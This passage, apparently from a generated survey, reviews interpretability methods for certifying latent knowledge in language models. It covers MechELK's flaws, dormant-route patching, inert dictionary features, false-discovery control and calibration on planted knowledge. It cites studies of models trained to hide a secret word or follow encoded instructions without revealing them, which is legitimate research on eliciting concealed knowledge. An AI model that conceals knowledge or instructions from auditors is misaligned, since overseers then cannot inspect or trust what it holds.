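| TruthfulQA | Llama 3 8B | 82.3% | 74.2% | 8.1 |
| TruthfulQA | Llama 3 70B | 86.7% | 78.5% | 8.2 |
| Quirky LM | Llama 3 8B | 83.1% | 76.8% | 6.3 |
| Quirky LM | Llama 3 70B | 87.4% | 81.2% | 6.2 |
| Deception | Llama 3 8B | 81.2% | 67.3% | 13.9 |
| Deception | Mistral 7B | 79.6% | 65.9% | 13.7 |

These accuracies are hard to interpret because the published algorithm takes the right answer as an input. It uses that answer to choose the layer, the features and the direction of the push, and then counts a success if the pushed model gives the answer. An accuracy of 82.3% therefore measures how often an auditor who already knows the answer can get Llama to produce it. The comparison with CCS isn't fair because CCS isn't given the answer.

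The paper also reports that MechELK's advantage over CCS grows with model size, from 4.1 points at 7B to 8.2 at 70B. The table doesn't support this. Within the Llama family, the advantage is practically the same at both sizes, and the table's only 7B result shows an advantage of 13.7 points. The size comparison also includes a 13B model that isn't in the list of models tested. The overall averages don't match the table either. Park and colleagues report 84.7% for MechELK and 78.5% for CCS, but the six rows average 83.4% and 74.0%.

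The score does filter out some cases. Without it, accuracy on TruthfulQA in the 8B model fell from 82.3% to 76.1%, and the share of cases without latent knowledge that the method wrongly passed rose from 12.7% to 24.3%. But counting wrong passes requires an independent list of facts the model lacks. Nobody has such a list for TruthfulQA, and the definition can't be used to make one, because under it nearly every wrong answer counts as latent knowledge.

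### A feature that reads one thing and changes another

MechELK tests a feature only by pushing it, but a fuller set of interventions would not be enough to repair the rule, as a numerical example from Lamsiyah and colleagues shows. Prompt A gives (2, 0, 1), prompt B gives (0, 0, 0), and the output is the sum of the second and third coordinates. A feature that reads and writes along the patched direction, v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, has an activation of 1.41 on A and 0 on B. It distinguishes the prompts perfectly, but only because it reads the first coordinate, which the later layers ignore. It affects the output through the second coordinate, which is dormant (zero on ordinary prompts).

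Each unit of push along v raises the output by 0.71. If the output were the answer's probability, the feature would easily pass Park and colleagues' threshold. It also passes the test of exchanging natural values between prompts. Installing A's value in B is the patch that succeeded before, and removing it from A gives (1, −1, 1), with an output of 0, which eliminates the whole difference. If damage upstream turned A into (0, 0, 0), restoring the feature's value would bring the output back to 1, so the feature passes the rescue test too. It gets a full score on every test, although only the third coordinate matters in the unedited model.

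Copying the coordinates one at a time reveals the problem.

| Copied from A into B | New vector | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Whole vector | (2, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Value along v | (1, 1, 0) | 1 |
| First coordinate only | (2, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Second coordinate only | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Third coordinate only | (0, 0, 1) | 1 |

All these tests give the feature a natural value, but they produce unnatural vectors because the edits set the second coordinate to 1 or −1, and it is always zero on ordinary prompts. In a real model nobody knows in advance which directions are dormant, but an auditor can estimate them by recording the model's vectors on many varied prompts and finding the directions in which those vectors differ. Restricting the edit to the directions that differ turns the change (1, 1, 0) into (1, 0, 0), and the effect disappears. The estimate requires far more prompts than the eleven or fewer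 in each of Guo and colleagues' groups.

Lamsiyah and colleagues present the example as an illustration and don't suggest that trained dictionaries contain many such features. They draw from it a rule for grading evidence. They count a targeted edit with the predicted effect as moderate evidence that a feature plays a part in the model's own computation. Stronger evidence also requires controls for reconstruction error and tests of alternative routes to the output. Each grade applies to one claim in one setting, so the same experiment can be strong evidence that a feature is useful for steering but only moderate evidence about mechanism.

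### Reading and writing come apart when the true features are known

Reading and writing can also give different results in a trained dictionary. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) built a very small network whose true features are known because Bal generated the data from them. The network had only 8 dimensions for 32 features, and it dropped the 10 least important and represented the other 22. Bal then trained dictionaries of 128 entries on the network's internal state. For each true feature, Bal found the entry closest in direction and counted it as a match if the cosine was at least 0.90.

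The better dictionary matched all 22 features. Two of the matches, with cosines of 0.9997 and 0.9998, were never active when their feature was present. In both cases the network had stored two features in opposite directions along a single axis. The dictionary learned one entry for the axis, and because that entry's activations can't be negative, it responds to only one of the two features.

Ablating such an entry has exactly zero effect on the silent feature, but steering with it works if the auditor pushes it below zero. Bal found five such pairs across two dictionaries, in which steering moved the silent feature 143 to 310 times as much as it moved the other features on average. An auditor who only steered would certify the entry as a way to control the feature, while one who only ablated would reject it. An auditor who monitored the entry's activation would never detect the feature.

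In Bal's network, the feature's direction is right but the dictionary's encoder fails, whereas in Lamsiyah and colleagues' example the direction was wrong and the edit opened a route that the model doesn't use. Bal therefore says monitoring and steering need separate tests, and recommends repeating both whenever anyone retrains the dictionary.

The size of the problem in language models is still unclear. Bal's abstract reports that up to 77% of well-matched features are inert, but this figure comes from an earlier run with a deliberately poor dictionary, and only one of the 17 inert matches in that run met the 0.90 threshold. In a later run, the poor dictionary had 3 inert features among 18 proper matches. Bal also tried 83 concepts on one layer of GPT-2 small with a lower threshold of 0.5. Only seven concepts had a match, and one of those matches was inert. A single dictionary entry was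 the nearest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law, so matching by direction alone would have given the same feature several incompatible labels.

### Testing thousands of features at once

A good test for one feature becomes unreliable when an auditor applies it to a whole dictionary. Suppose 10,000 features have no effect on an answer and the auditor tests each at the 5% significance level. About 500 will pass by chance. If another 100 features have an effect and all pass, five out of six certificates will be false. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) points out that the usual ways of validating features, including interventions, don't control for this.

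The strictest remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of tests, so that each of the 10,000 features must pass at 0.0005%. This makes even one false pass unlikely, but it also rejects many real effects. A milder remedy controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of passes that are false.

Khera's *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* combines this with a test that the auditor can stop at any time. For each feature, the test compares the model's output with and without ablation on successive prompts and keeps a running score, like a gambler's winnings. In a simple version, the gambler starts with 1 and stakes a fifth of the current total on each prompt, betting that ablation will make the right answer less probable. A win multiplies the total by 1.2 and a loss by 0.8. If ablation has no effect, wins and losses are equally likely and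 the total doesn't grow on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The auditor can therefore check the total after every prompt and stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Doing the same with an ordinary significance test would produce extra false passes.

With K features and a target rate of α, the procedure sorts the totals and passes the top k features, for the largest k at which the kth total is at least

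K / (αk)

Khera tested 89 candidate features in GPT-2 small on completing sentences like the one about John and Mary, with a target rate of 5%. Six passed, so each needed a total of at least 89 / (0.05 × 6), or about 297. In the simple version above, a feature whose ablation hurts on 80% of prompts would typically reach that total after about 56 prompts. The guarantee holds even when features depend on one another, which matters because dictionary directions overlap. None of the 89 passed under another method of controlling false discoveries, which compares each feature with a synthetic stand-in. Five of the six that passed under Khera's procedure already had published interpretations that fit the task. In a synthetic test with known answers, the procedure made no false discoveries in ten runs.

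This is the right way to search a dictionary for features with an effect. But it only rejects the hypothesis that ablating the feature does nothing, which can be false for many reasons. With enough prompts, even tiny effects like those of the single-word features in Gemma 2 2B will pass. General damage to the model would also pass, unless the auditor bets on the difference between this ablation and a random one of similar size. The 83 features that failed may still matter, since later layers can compensate for an ablation. The task also requires no stored knowledge, so even a perfect result would certify a step in a computation rather than knowledge of a fact. Guo and colleagues make the related criticism that controlling selection errors and testing only by ablation leaves the effects of other interventions, such as steering, unexamined.

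*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) uses similar betting methods to put a guaranteed interval around the *size* of an effect, which avoids the problem of tiny but statistically significant results. On the same task in GPT-2 small, 102 tests were enough to certify that restoring 13 attention heads recovers at least 90% of normal behaviour. Certifying only three heads at the same level took 110 tests. Because both sets pass, an auditor can't tell from the certificate which of them is "the" mechanism.

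The certificate also depends on which edits the auditor samples. Asiaee reduced an image classifier to half its hidden units and tested whether the two networks still agreed when values from one image replaced values from another. When each unit had a 10% chance of being replaced, the networks agreed 99% of the time, and 64 tests were enough to certify at least 90% agreement. With a 50% chance, agreement fell to 69% and the same claim failed. Scoring can also affect the result, because Asiaee counts a recovery below zero as zero. An edit that helps by 50% on one prompt and does 50% harm on another would therefore average 25% instead of zero. Asiaee acknowledges a larger limitation, which is that the method reliably estimates a stated effect but can't establish whether that effect captures the causal structure of interest.

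### Stating the assumptions behind a verdict

An intervention's effect is evidence about mechanism or knowledge only under further assumptions, which few researchers state. Lin and Liu (2026), in a position paper on identification assumptions in interpretability, sum up the problem as "Validation is not identification". Identification assumptions are the conditions under which an experiment's result would settle a causal question. In a patching experiment, one of them is that the patch doesn't act through a normally dormant route. This assumption fails in the example with the vector (2, 0, 1).

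Lin and Liu examined ten well-known interpretability papers. One person coded each paper on four points, and none of the papers met the full standard on the first three.

| Point coded | Met in full | Partly | Not met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract makes a causal claim and gives its basis | 0 | 2 make the claim without the basis | 8 only imply a causal claim |
| Main text states its identification assumptions in a dedicated section | 0 | 6 | 4 |
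| Paper tests an assumption in a way that could refute it | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Paper keeps validation scores apart from identification | 2 | 3 | 5 |

The two papers that kept validation and identification apart were written to expose flaws in existing methods. This agrees with what Joshi and colleagues found when they compared the wording of interpretability papers with the causal ladder. But Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately, so the counts can't show how common the omission is. The standard on the second point is also strict, since a paper that explains its assumptions carefully in several places only partly meets it.

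A larger audit of 30 papers by two coders provides weaker evidence than its size suggests. Neither coder found a dedicated section in any paper, but they worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, which were unlikely to reveal one. They agreed only weakly on whether papers disclosed their assumptions (a kappa of 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Between 19 and 26 of the papers used a validation score in place of identification, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements.

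Their recommendation doesn't depend on these counts. They want authors to list each assumption with the evidence for it and a result that would count against it. MechELK's list would have to include the assumption that a push raises the right answer's probability *because* the model holds the fact. Wrong answers passing as often as right ones would count against that assumption, and writing this down would probably have prompted the missing control. But listing an assumption doesn't make it true, and a paper could list all its assumptions without testing any of the important ones.

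### Calibrating a rule on planted knowledge

A certification rule can pass a model that lacks the knowledge or fail one that has it. To measure how often each error occurs, researchers need models for which they already know whether the knowledge is present. They can train such models themselves.

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B to play a guessing game. Each copy gives hints about one secret word without saying it, and the word never appears in the copy's training text or prompt. The hints show that the model has worked out the word, so an auditor who fails to find it has missed something the model knows. The researchers tried several ways of finding the word, using ten prompts per model. One was the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to the residual vector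 at a middle layer.

| Method | Secret found on at least one prompt | Secret found, average over prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Most active dictionary feature | 35% | 12% |
| Five most active dictionary features | 55% | 35% |
| Logit lens, five guesses | 75% | 35% |
| Another language model reads the hints, one guess | 95% | 54.5% |

An auditor who declared the word absent whenever it was missing from the top five features on all ten prompts would be wrong about nine of the 20 models. Reading the model's ordinary output worked far better, but that output consisted of hints, which are unusually revealing.

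Measuring how often a test falsely certifies knowledge requires a control model that lacks that knowledge. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) planted a secret word or the user's gender in Gemma 2 9B, and trained Llama 3.3 70B to follow encoded instructions without revealing them. They used the original models, before this training, as controls. A small language model then tried to guess each secret, with or without readings from the larger model's internal state. On ordinary prompts, readings from the trained models generally helped it. The same readings from the original models didn't help and sometimes misled it, except in Llama, which could already decode some of the instructions before training. The larger the model, the harder it is to guarantee that a control lacks the knowledge being tested.

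How researchers plant the knowledge also affects the error rates. For an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained the Gemma models only on text related to the secret. This left such a strong trace that the secret word was unrealistically easy to read from the models' internal state. They later mixed in ten times as much unrelated conversation to prevent this. They still caution that a secret learned in one short round of training may be easier to find than knowledge a model picked up gradually, which could be spread more widely through its internal state.

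Both studies calibrate readings, but the same design would work for a rule based on feature edits. Researchers would teach invented facts to some copies of a model and withhold them from others. An auditor would then apply the rule to every copy without knowing which had been taught the facts. This would require many copies. If none of 20 models without the fact passed, the true rate of false passes could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 1% would take 299 such models with no false passes. Testing several facts per model would reduce the number of models needed, but facts in the same model aren't independent trials.

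The resulting error rates may not hold at another model size, partly because a fixed threshold can be easier to pass in one model than in another. If one unit of push adds 0.7 logits in the guessing model with four equally likely answers, the model scores 0.13 on Park and colleagues' test and fails, as it should. If one unit adds 0.9 logits in a larger model that is guessing in the same way, that model scores 0.17 and passes. Dictionaries also differ, since a secret word that has its own feature in one model may share a feature with other words in another. The published results can't show how much these differences matter in practice, because Cywiński and colleagues planted different kinds of secret in the 9B and 70B models.

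Even if the error rates carried over, the certificates would not be equally trustworthy. Suppose a rule detects 91.4% of the facts that a model holds but doesn't express, and wrongly passes 12.7% of the facts the model lacks. Park and colleagues report these rates for Llama 3 8B. Suppose also that an auditor applies the rule to 1,000 questions that each model got wrong.

| Facts the model actually holds | Correct passes | False passes | Share of passes that are correct |
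|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of 1,000 | 91 | 114 | 44% |
| 500 of 1,000 | 457 | 64 | 88% |

If the small model holds few of the tested facts and the large one holds half of them, a rule with the same error rates in both will give passes that are mostly wrong for the small model and mostly right for the large one. To judge how far to trust a pass, the auditor needs an estimate of how many of these facts each model holds, which is close to what the audit is meant to find out.
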